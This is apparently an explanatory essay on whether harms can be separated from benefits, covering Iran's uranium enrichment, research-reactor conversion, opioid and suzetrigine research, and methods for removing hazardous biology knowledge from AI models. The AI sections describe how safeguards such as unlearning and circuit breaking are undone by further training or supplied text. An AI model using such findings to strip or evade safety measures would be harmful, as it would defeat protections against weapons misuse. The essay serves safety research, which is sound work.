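Iran is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and says it has a right to enrich uranium. In a 2015 deal with six world powers, it agreed to keep enrichment below 4% and to accept close inspection. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, far more than a power station needs. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA estimates Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material on 13 June 2025.

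That day, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The day before the bombing began, Iran had told the IAEA about another plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit the next day. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

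Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. On 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of stonewalling, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The day before, Iran had told the IAEA's member states that the attacks and the threat of more made normal inspections impossible. It added that the United States sits on the IAEA's board and might use what inspectors learned to choose targets. Inspection needs the consent of the country inspected, and governments are least likely to give it in wartime, when other countries most want to know what they have.

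In the preceding quarter, inspectors visited only one Iranian site, the undamaged power station at Bushehr, which runs on fuel from Russia. The dispute is over enrichment, and Iran could have nuclear electricity without enriching uranium itself. But importing fuel means relying on suppliers, and Iran has reason to doubt that foreign governments will keep their agreements. Imported fuel is not a full substitute for enrichment for a government that values independence or the option of building a bomb.

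### New fuel for research reactors

Engineers have also tried to remove the danger from nuclear technology by changing the fuel. Many research reactors, which scientists use for experiments and for making medical isotopes, once ran on uranium enriched to about 90%. A thief or a government could have turned this fuel into a bomb without further enrichment. Guards can protect such fuel, but the National Academies call that approach impermanent by definition and prefer to eliminate the material.

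The United States began converting these reactors to fuel below 20% in 1978. Maintaining their performance is difficult. Uranium at 90% contains about four and a half times as much uranium-235 as the same weight at 20%, so designers have to fit at least that much more uranium into the same space. For two reactor cores at Kyoto University, the United States, Japan, South Korea and France spent a decade working on a dense new alloy of uranium and molybdenum. *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), from NNSA, the US agency in charge of the programme, reports that the new fuel maintains the reactor's performance. NNSA counts 111 reactors that it has converted or confirmed as shut down.

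By 2020, 33 countries and Taiwan had got rid of all their highly enriched uranium, and nearly 7 tons had left civilian sites, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020). In 2026, Venezuela gave up its last 13.5 kilograms, from a reactor shut since the early 1990s, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026).

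The remaining reactors are harder to convert because many have unusual designs and need performance that no approved low-enriched fuel can deliver. In 2009, NNSA expected to finish the conversions by 2018, but Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time, not more money* later reported a target of 2035 for the last European reactors. In June 2026, American regulators were still working on converting reactors at MIT, the University of Missouri and a federal laboratory, according to NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026).

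The cost of conversion thus rises steeply towards the end, much like the cost of eliminating the last tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Some danger also remains after conversion, because low-enriched fuel contains more uranium-238 and so produces more plutonium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation therefore recommends shipping out the spent fuel or monitoring any plant that could reprocess it.

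### Waste and accidents

Nuclear power also has by-product hazards. When nuclei split, they leave radioactive fragments that are unwanted in a power station and can poison a wide area if they escape. In an early paper on reactor safety, McCullough compared running a reactor to making explosives and virulent poison under the same roof.

No reactor can avoid producing these fragments, just as no coal fire can avoid producing carbon dioxide, but the fragments are much easier to contain. A large reactor discharges about 25 tonnes of spent fuel a year, whereas a coal plant of the same size gives off more than six million tonnes of carbon dioxide. From 1983 to 2014, American power companies paid the government $1 per megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity to dispose of the waste. They passed this small charge on to their customers. The government still has no permanent place to put the waste, mainly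 because states don't want it.

Preventing accidental releases costs more. A thick containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside at Three Mile Island in 1979, while the reactor at Chernobyl had no such building. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, American operators spent roughly $4 billion on extra pumps, generators and other protection, or about $40 million per reactor. Safety rules have also made new reactors more expensive, though analysts disagree about how much. An accident can cost far more than these precautions. In 2023, the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at ¥23.4 trillion, or about $160 billion. These safety measures don't require a power station to produce less electricity, but they also don't stop a government from using an enrichment plant to make a bomb.

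### The comparison with AI

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has suggested an AI equivalent of the US nuclear regulator. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that such comparisons are misleading. They write that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use. Power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessing, which Klyman and Piliero consider unique to bomb-making. AI has no such line, because a system that helps a chemist find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

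Klyman and Piliero are right about power stations but overstate how sharp the line is between civil and military use. Research reactors have used bomb-grade uranium for peaceful work, and France reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations. They also support their claim with American agreements under which other countries receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. Those agreements are promises, and the Saudi deal shows that governments can change the terms. The line depends a good deal on treaties, inspectors and export controls.

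The physics of fission nevertheless made the negotiators' task easier. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, making either takes a large plant, and an inspector can measure whether a uranium sample is enriched to 4% or 60%. The closest equivalent to uranium in AI is the advanced chip. Klyman and Piliero note that developers cannot train a leading model without such chips, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply. But counting chips shows only how large a model someone could train, and the same training can teach a model to help both chemists and terrorists. Nobody has a single number, like the enrichment level, that separates civil AI from dangerous AI.

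AI models are also easy to copy. Nuclear inspectors can audit uranium because a missing kilogram shows up in the accounts, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Klyman and Piliero add that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards. A company can keep its model on its own computers and sell access to vetted customers, much as a nuclear fuel supplier sells fuel but keeps its enrichment plant at home. This works only while customers can't download an equally capable model.

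The most important difference between nuclear power and AI may be how much customers gain from greater capability. An ordinary power station gains nothing from uranium enriched to 90%, so the Emirates could accept a limit on their nuclear capability and lose very little electricity. One difference Klyman and Piliero list is that AI's advantages do not level off. If they are right, any limit governments set on AI capability would deprive users of some benefit.

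## Opioid painkillers

Morphine and other opioids are among the most effective painkillers doctors have, but they are addictive, and an overdose can slow a person's breathing until it stops. A patient in severe pain who takes less morphine gets less relief, whereas limiting a power station's fuel to 5% uranium-235 does not make the station less useful. Chemists have tried since the nineteenth century to make an opioid that relieves pain without these dangers.

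### The mu-opioid receptor

Morphine acts on the mu-opioid receptor, a protein on the surface of nerve cells that normally responds to chemicals the body makes, such as endorphins. When morphine attaches, the receptor activates G proteins inside the cell, which make the cell less likely to fire or pass on a signal.

Morphine's effect depends on where the cell is. In the pain pathways of the spinal cord and brain, fewer pain signals get through. In the brain's reward system, morphine quiets cells that usually hold back dopamine, so dopamine rises and the patient feels pleasure. In the brainstem, it slows the cells that set the rhythm of breathing. Morphine travels in the blood and reaches all these places at once. With repeated use, the nerves adapt, so the patient needs more of the drug for the same relief and feels ill without it.

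In 1996, Hans Matthes and co-authors in Brigitte Kieffer's laboratory in Strasbourg bred mice without a working mu receptor. They inserted a piece of foreign DNA into the receptor's gene, as *Exploring Pharmacological Functions of Alternatively Spliced Variants of the Mu Opioid Receptor* describes. Morphine did not relieve pain in these mice or make them physically dependent. In a standard test of reward, unlike normal mice, they did not come to prefer the place where they had received the drug. *Opioid Analgesia and Opioid-Induced Adverse Effects* adds that opioids of this type do not slow breathing in mice without the receptor. Morphine still relieves pain in mice that instead lack one of the other two main opioid receptors.

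These experiments show that morphine's pain relief and its dangers both depend on the mu receptor. They do not show whether a drug could trigger only some of the receptor's effects, reach only some of the receptors, or relieve pain without using the receptor.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. Weibel, Reiss and colleagues (2013), in *Mu Opioid Receptors on Primary Afferent Nav1.8 Neurons Contribute to Opiate-Induced Analgesia*, removed the receptor only from pain-sensing nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, and found that those nerves account for part of the pain relief. The slowed breathing starts in the brain, so an opioid that stayed out of the brain might be safer, but it would also be a weaker painkiller. Loperamide, a common remedy for diarrhoea, is an opioid that barely enters the brain at normal doses. It relieves diarrhoea through the same action on the gut that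 constipates people who take opioids for pain.

### Heroin and biased opioids

The German company Bayer began selling heroin as a cough medicine in 1898, promoted it as less habit-forming than morphine, and stopped making it in 1913. Chemists make heroin by attaching two acetyl groups to the morphine molecule. These groups speed the drug's entry into the brain, where the body removes them and turns most of the drug back into morphine. Heroin is thus largely a faster way of getting morphine to the same receptor, and that speed makes it more addictive.

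A century later, researchers had a better idea of what to change. An active mu receptor also attracts a protein called β-arrestin2, which helps to switch the receptor off and may send signals of its own. Laura Bohn and co-workers found that morphine relieved pain more strongly and for longer in mice without this protein. In 2005, her group reported that morphine also slowed these mice's breathing less. If pain relief came through G proteins and slow breathing through β-arrestin2, a drug that activated only the G-protein path might relieve pain without slowing breathing. Pharmacologists call such a drug a biased agonist.

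Many laboratories began designing biased drugs before anyone had independently repeated the breathing experiment, according to *A Balancing Act*, a review of opioid research. Oliceridine was the first of these drugs to complete large clinical trials. *Morphine‐induced respiratory depression is independent of β‐arrestin2 signalling* (Kliewer, Gillis and colleagues, 2020) reports that it relieved pain but did not prove safer than morphine for patients' breathing. American regulators approved oliceridine in 2020 for use in hospitals, with the usual opioid warnings about addiction and slowed breathing.

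Kliewer and colleagues also repeated the mouse experiment in three laboratories, in Germany, Australia and Britain. Each laboratory used the same strain of mice as the 2005 study and measured their breathing in chambers that detect small changes in air pressure or flow. Morphine slowed breathing as much in mice without β-arrestin2 as in normal mice, and larger doses slowed it more in both. The groups were small, often six mice, so the experiments could have missed a slight difference, but three teams using different equipment are very unlikely to have missed a large one.

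A San Francisco laboratory got the same result. In *ß-arrestin 2 germline knockout does not attenuate opioid respiratory depression*, Bachmutsky, Wei and colleagues (2021) write that opioid overdoses killed more than 400,000 people in the United States between 1999 and 2018, which they give as a reason so many people had hoped for a different result.

In another experiment, some of the same researchers altered the mu receptor itself so that it could not attract β-arrestin2. Morphine relieved pain better in these mice, but it still slowed their breathing. Both effects therefore seem to come through G proteins, and blocking the β-arrestin2 path does not separate them.

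### The new OxyContin pill

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid oxycodone that the American company Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Each pill contained a large dose that dissolved over 12 hours. Regulators expected the slow release to put off people looking for a high, but anyone could crush the pill and get the whole dose at once. In 2010, Purdue replaced it with a version that is hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed their pills whole got the same relief as before. The new version made the most dangerous ways of taking the drug more difficult, but it was not designed to separate pain relief from pleasure, since it acts on the same receptor.

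The new pill replaced the old one everywhere in the country at about the same time, while states were also introducing other drug policies. A simple comparison of deaths before and after could not isolate its effect. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, therefore compared states in which OxyContin misuse had been common with states in which it had been rare. In national surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused it in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. The basic equation is

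Yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + δₜMₛ + εₛₜ.

Here *Y* is the heroin death rate in state *s* and year *t*, and *M* is the state's rate of OxyContin misuse before the change. α allows for lasting differences between states, γ for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, and ε for chance. The coefficient δ measures how much higher the heroin death rate was in a given year, compared with 2009, for each extra percentage point of earlier misuse. If the new pill drove people to heroin, δ should be close to zero before the change and positive after it.

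Alpert and colleagues found that by 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse in a state was associated with 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The gap in misuse between Rhode Island and Illinois implies about 2.2 more deaths per 100,000, compared with an earlier national rate of about 1. OxyContin misuse fell by 0.8 points for each extra point of earlier misuse. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives roughly 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point of misuse that the new pill prevented.

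The result held up in several checks. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general did not. Leaving out Florida, which had just closed many clinics that sold opioids freely, hardly changed the estimate. There was also no similar rise in cocaine deaths.

From 2010 to 2013, heroin deaths per person rose by 101% nationally. Alpert and colleagues estimate that they would have risen by 21% without the new pill, which would make the pill responsible for as much as 80% of the increase. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between states because it requires a guess about a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed. They found no fall in total overdose deaths, though that estimate is imprecise.

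The results of the change looked worse ten years later. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that deaths from fentanyl and cocaine later grew faster in places more exposed to it, and that overdoses as a whole increased. In West Virginia, a general fall in shipments of prescription opioids may have mattered more than the new pill, according to *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*. Pharmacies there had received large quantities of hydrocodone, a different opioid that the change to OxyContin did not affect.

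The new OxyContin pill preserved patients' pain relief, and misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%. But many of the people who crushed pills wanted the effect on the reward system, which heroin could also provide. In one survey of 153 OxyContin users, a third had replaced it with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3% had stopped taking drugs. A test of whether a harm is separable must therefore count any harm that moves to another product. Alpert and colleagues point out that the balance could improve over time, since a pill that is hard to crush may keep some people from starting.

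### Suzetrigine

On 30 January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration approved suzetrigine, a painkiller that does not act on opioid receptors. Nerves send signals as electrical pulses, which begin when channels in the nerve cell's outer membrane open and let sodium in. Suzetrigine blocks Nav1.8, one of the body's nine main types of sodium channel. Nav1.8 occurs mostly in pain-sensing nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, so blocking it reduces the number of pain signals that reach the brain.

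Dentists have long used drugs that block sodium channels to numb the jaw. Those drugs also block channels that the heart and brain need, so doctors mostly have to confine them to one part of the body. The painkiller suzetrigine is more than 31,000 times as selective for one type of sodium channel, Nav1.8, as for the others, according to *From ion channel biology to clinical practice* (Bravo, Ajala and colleagues, 2026). Patients can therefore take it as a pill. It enters the brain, but Nav1.8 is almost absent there.

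Vertex, which makes suzetrigine, tested it in two large trials, one with 1,118 people who had had a tummy tuck and the other with 1,073 who had had a bunion removed. Patients received suzetrigine, a placebo, or a combination of hydrocodone and acetaminophen (paracetamol). They rated their pain from 0 to 10 over 48 hours, and the researchers added up the reduction over that time. Dividing the totals by 48 gives an average reduction after a tummy tuck of 2.5 points with suzetrigine, 2.3 with the opioid combination and 1.5 with the placebo. After bunion surgery, the averages were 2.1, 2.5 and 1.5.

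Suzetrigine beat the placebo in both trials, by about a point in one and 0.6 in the other. It did about as well as the opioid after a tummy tuck and somewhat worse after bunion surgery. Ebell (2025), in *Suzetrigine Was More Effective Than Placebo and Similar to Hydrocodone-Acetaminophen*, reports no significant difference from the opioid, whereas Bravo and colleagues report a significant disadvantage after bunion surgery. Whether the difference is significant seems to depend on how the analysis treats patients who also took ibuprofen. *Clinical Efficacy and Safety Profile of Suzetrigine* notes that the disadvantage was no longer significant once the analysis included the ibuprofen.

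The comparison was also easy for suzetrigine because the opioid dose, as Ebell notes, was at the low end of the usual range. Ebell would have liked a comparison with ibuprofen alone. Suzetrigine costs $227 for a week, far more than the opioid or ibuprofen. ASRA's *Suzetrigine as a Non-Opioid Analgesic* (2025) adds that the bunion patients had nerve blocks and other painkillers around the time of surgery, and nobody knows how much these contributed.

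None of the trials reported addiction or dangerously slow breathing, but none was designed to measure them, and no patient in the acute pain trials took suzetrigine for more than 14 days. The evidence that it is not addictive comes mainly from how it works and from animal tests. Rats that stopped taking it after 30 days showed none of the withdrawal signs that morphine causes. *Could Suzetrigine Help Patients Avoid Opioid Refills After Knee Replacement?* (Kariyawasam-Chavez, 2026) describes early evidence that suzetrigine may reduce opioid use in practice. In the study, patients who took it alongside other painkillers were less likely to need more opioids after two weeks. However, the study compared them with earlier patients, so other changes in care could explain some of the difference.

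### The uses that remain

Suzetrigine has so far done less well against chronic pain. In a 12-week trial for sciatica (pain from a pinched nerve in the lower back), patients' pain ratings fell by 2.02 points with suzetrigine and 1.98 with a placebo. The trial showed no sign of a benefit, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. In another trial, of 192 people with nerve pain from diabetes, ratings fell by about 2.2 points with suzetrigine, about as much as with pregabalin, an existing drug. That trial had no placebo group, and the sciatica trial shows that ratings can fall by about 2 points on a placebo alone. A larger trial in diabetic nerve pain is due to finish in May 2027, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06628908*.

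A long record of failure is stronger evidence that a harm is inseparable from a benefit when the attempts used different mechanisms. It took 127 years to get from heroin to suzetrigine, and someone who looked at the failures along the way could reasonably have concluded that strong pain relief and addiction were inseparable. But heroin, oliceridine and the new OxyContin pill all act on the mu receptor, so their failures are evidence about that receptor and little evidence about other ways of relieving pain. The same caution applies to AI, where some researchers propose systems that would be useful without pursuing goals.

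Suzetrigine, which relieves pain through a new mechanism, has reduced the share of harm that is inseparable from pain relief only for some uses. A person recovering from bunion surgery may now be able to avoid opioids, while someone with a crushed leg or advanced cancer will usually still need them. Bravo and colleagues see suzetrigine mainly as an addition to opioids rather than a replacement.

The share of prescriptions a substitute replaces can also differ from the share of harm it removes. If suzetrigine replaced 40% of opioid prescriptions, but those patients would have suffered only 15% of the overdoses, 85% would remain. Short courses after minor surgery are probably among the safer uses of opioids. Suzetrigine would not provide pleasure or prevent withdrawal for people who take heroin or fentanyl for those reasons.

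## Dangerous biological knowledge in AI models

Chemists cannot change what the mu-opioid receptor does, but AI developers can choose the text from which a language model learns biology. If the dangerous facts are in a small part of that text, a developer could leave that part out. The model might still be able to explain photosynthesis or check the design of a crop trial, but not help someone make a virus more dangerous.

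An AI model could give a would-be attacker expertise they lack. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can block requests for such help, but the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download, has to limit what the model knows.

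Experiments on real weapons knowledge would be dangerous to publish, so researchers use stand-ins, usually WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions about subjects close to weapons work, such as viral genetics, and left out anything directly harmful.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a capability from a finished model. The developer collects texts for the model to forget and others for it to retain, then adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the first set and about as well as before on the second. In a common method called RMU, the developer pushes the model's internal activity on the dangerous texts towards a random pattern.

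Further training to suppress dangerous knowledge tends to have a shallow effect. Pretraining spreads knowledge over billions of weights, and brief further training usually changes them only enough to keep that knowledge out of the model's answers. O'Brien and colleagues found good evidence of this with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activity on harmful text. Later training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, and the model's scores on hazardous questions rose again. The model could hardly have learned virology from articles on other subjects, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

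Unlearning also damages a model's knowledge of related science. Ronchetti explains in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) that questions about designing a vaccine and about making a virus spread faster use much the same vocabulary, so a model's early layers represent them similarly. A model also stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share weights and a change aimed at one alters others.

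Ronchetti tries to avoid this by restricting which changes are allowed. Write *h* for the activity entering a layer and Δ*W* for the change to the layer's weights. Ronchetti records the activity that harmless questions from the same field produce, finds its main directions, *V*, and permits only changes of the form

ΔW(I − VVᵀ).

If *h* lies along those directions, VVᵀ*h* equals *h*, so the change has no effect on it. The method can alter only the part of *h* outside those directions, so the layer processes most harmless questions as before. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, complied with 22.5% of hazardous requests before the change and 3.9% after it. Compliance fell less in Gemma-3-4B, which is about the same size, from 30.6% to 23.3%. Both models still answered all the matched harmless questions correctly.

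This comes close to a test that holds the benefit fixed. On questions from several dual-use subjects, the method removed 83% of the hazard in one model and 24% in the other. Such a wide gap between similar models suggests that much of the remaining hazard comes from the limits of the method rather than the subject. Ronchetti also checked whether the knowledge came back, but only over 100 steps of further training.

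In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) directly measured the damage to a model's knowledge of virology. Their 14-billion-parameter model initially answered 42.7% of hazardous questions and 34.3% of ordinary virology questions correctly, all of them open-ended. They then compared their own method with two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, and with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline.

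| Method | Fall in correct hazardous answers | Fall in correct virology answers |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 94% | 84% |
| Refusal training | 95% | 37% |
| RMU | 80% | 28% |
| Marking | 88% | 14% |

In the marking method, the developer puts a special symbol before dangerous sentences during further training. The model learns to answer dangerous questions when the symbol is present and refuse otherwise, and the developer never gives customers the symbol. Marking removed more of the hazard than RMU and reduced the model's virology ability half as much. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, however, and Lee and colleagues intend the method only for companies that keep their models on their own computers.

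Wrong answers can also be dangerous. After RMU, the model rarely refused hazardous questions and usually got them wrong, but at least one of three AI judges found usable detail in 13.8% of its replies, compared with 45% for the untreated model.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material before the model learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, started with about 410 million web documents.

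The first step was a keyword screen. A language model picked out 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the target subjects. A simple program then searched every document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set.

A word list flags too many documents. In a test that included ordinary web pages, it flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged belonged to the target subjects. The researchers therefore trained a classifier, a small model that sorts documents into types, on about 198,000 labelled examples and used it to select which flagged documents to drop. Because the classifier processed less than a tenth of the collection, the whole process added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

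The last step is to train a model from scratch on the remaining data. Filtering therefore adds little cost for a developer already planning a new model, but a developer with a finished model would have to pay for training again.

O'Brien and colleagues trained a baseline model with 6.9 billion parameters on all the text, and several models of the same size on filtered text. A strict filter dropped every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the total. A milder one also used the classifier in the final stage of training, when the data includes more scientific papers. Many WMDP-Bio questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore left out 405 questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version of the test that never presents the choices side by side.

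Averaged over the two versions, the baseline scored 39.7% on the hazardous questions, the model with the mild filter 30.4%, and the model with the strict filter 29.9%. Guessing would score 25%. On four general tests, the three models averaged 56.1%, 57.9% and 55.5%, respectively. The mild filter removed 63% of the baseline's advantage over guessing, with no measured loss on the general tests. The strict filter removed another 3% of that advantage, but its model scored more than two points lower on the general tests than the mildly filtered one. Differences this small could be chance, since they come from single training runs, but they fit the usual pattern in which removing the last part of a harm requires the greatest sacrifice.

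The effects of filtering also lasted longer than those of unlearning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on biological papers, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training could.

Filtering training data does not work for every kind of harm. When other researchers filtered out toxic language, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise scientific facts because these appear in few documents, so a developer can remove most of the sources. Rudeness requires no special facts, they suggest, so a model can still learn it from ordinary words.

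### Missing facts and the ability to use them

Filtered models can still answer many questions about virology when they are given the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed facts, but not the general ability to read a technical passage and draw conclusions from it.

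Most customers pay for a model's ability to use unfamiliar text. A model needs this ability to summarise a contract, and can apply it equally to a virology paper. So even if developers can remove dangerous knowledge without making a model less useful, removing its ability to use such knowledge would probably make it less useful. This problem is more acute for hacking, which depends more on skill than on stored facts.

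Circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the supplied abstracts, so filtering and circuit breaking work well together. But no combination the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

They also point out that if a search tool can find a dangerous paper, a person can find and read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can explain a paper that the person would not have understood, or combine it with ten others. A company could, however, make use of this weakness by giving vetted researchers a filtered model and a virology library, and withholding the library from everyone else.

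### Filtering single words

Filtering out whole documents also removes harmless text. If an article about indoor farming mentions salmonella once, the developer has to keep or drop the entire article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from the training data. Their models were too small to show any dangerous skill, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related knowledge to preserve.

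Researchers trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens. They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, either keeping the marked tokens as input without training the models to predict them or replacing them with a blank symbol.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown, the ratio of the computation used to train a filtered model to the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, blanking out tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. The slowdown from filtering whole documents was only about 30-fold.

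The figure of 7,000 probably involves some extrapolation. Training computation grows roughly with the square of model size in experiments like these, so the largest model would have used only about 900 times as much as the smallest. The figure also does not mean that the model was 7,000 times less capable in practice, but the filtered models did poorly on simpler tests too. They scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly answered contaminated food, while one of the filtered models answered "bullying, peer pressure, and social media".

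Their most useful result here is the trade-off they measured between the two subjects. They trained models with 521 million parameters, removing from 3% to 50% of the text, and plotted each model's error on medicine against its error on biology. We can read this as an abatement cost curve. The error on medicine shows how much of the hazard the filter has removed, and the error on biology shows how much other knowledge was lost with it. A stricter filter moves the developer along the curve, removing more of both.

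The curve for token filtering lies below the curve for document filtering, so a developer who filters tokens can remove the same amount of medical knowledge while losing less knowledge of biology. Token filtering reduces this loss much as a better scrubber lowers the cost of cleaning up a power station. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical, so document filtering also removed much non-medical text.

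A carbon cost curve shows the cost of cutting emissions in dollars, whereas filtering dangerous biology out of training data also removes some useful knowledge of biology. Developers can reduce that loss by spending more on larger models, which learned more of the useful biology from the text that remained. With enough training, even a fairly crude and aggressive filter came close to the best trade-off. Even the best filter slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, but it caused no noticeable loss in physics, history and other distant subjects.

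Timing matters too. When the researchers began filtering 40% of the way through training, it was about a tenth as effective.

### Removable modules

A developer may want to sell the public a model without knowledge of virology and sell a vaccine laboratory a model that has it. If the developer removes that knowledge by filtering the training data, it has to train two models, and many more if it wants to control several subjects separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get all the versions from one training run.

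They add small modules alongside the main part of each layer, one for each controlled subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the main part learns from it only about half the time. Knowledge specific to virology therefore collects in the module. The output of a layer is

main(h) + m₁ × virology(h) + m₂ × cybersecurity(h) + …,

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The researchers used four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Four switches allow 16 combinations.

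Each result is a compute ratio, the fraction of the baseline's training after which the baseline would have matched the model on a given subject. A developer wants a ratio near 1 for subjects it keeps and near 0 for those it removes. In models with 800 million parameters, ordinary filtering averaged 0.99 on general text. Making up the difference would take about 1% more training, or roughly $1 million on a $100 million training run, if the ratio held at that size. The modules worked about as well as filtering for both keeping and removing subjects, with a fifth of the training computation, because filtering required five separate runs to produce five versions.

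When only half of the training text was labelled, the modules did better than filtering, with a ratio of 0.60 on the subjects to be removed, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Even a ratio of 0.60 means that much of the knowledge remains in the model. The modules' advantage seems to arise because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs unlabelled virology papers.

Roland and colleagues tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size. They suggest that a small model mostly learns how language works, which it can pick up from any text, whereas a large one also learns things found only in virology papers. They acknowledge that when a dangerous capability overlaps substantially with a desired one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

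### Protein and genome models

Some AI models learn biology from sequences instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in missing letters in millions of natural proteins. Researchers can then use it to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein, or which parts of the chain touch when it folds. Genome models learn from DNA in a similar way. Their developers usually release the weights, so filtering the training data is the main safeguard.

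The developers of two well-known biological models excluded different viral data from training. Evo 2's developers trained their genome model without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept viruses that infect bacteria, which some doctors hope to use against bacterial infections. ESM3's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins when training the open version of their protein model. They found that this made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but only slightly worse for other proteins. Nobody knows how much the exclusion reduced Evo 2's abilities, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

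Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained versions of an older design, ESM-2, on filtered and unfiltered data, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They measured how well each model's ranking of mutations correlated with laboratory results, with 1 being perfect agreement. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for a model trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, the gains were 0.232 and 0.231 respectively.

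Filtering thus seems to separate viral from non-viral proteins very well, but most of the loss was in predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. A filter can therefore look effective on average but do little about some of the viruses that cause pandemics.

The effect also grew much less than the amount of data removed. In models with 650 million parameters, leaving out only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, raised the error on viral proteins by 0.102 units. Leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data, raised it by 0.161 units, so the smaller removal produced nearly two-thirds of the effect of the larger one.

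However, further training on the excluded sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, for under $80 of computing even in the largest model. Carbon dioxide stored underground counts as abatement only while it stays there, and filtering an open-weight model similarly helps only until someone retrains it on the missing data. The cost of restoration rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Restricting access to the sequences of the most dangerous virus families may work better, at least for those not already in wide circulation. Most viral sequences are public today, but Maiwald and colleagues found that models learned little about a virus family whose sequences they had never seen.

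### The cost to vaccine and antiviral research

These researchers all report little or no loss, but they measured it outside the field they removed. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of both their general test and their test of harmless biology because questions on those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous ones. Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology and the treatment of disease as part of the hazard. Maiwald and colleagues set out to protect only knowledge of non-viral proteins.

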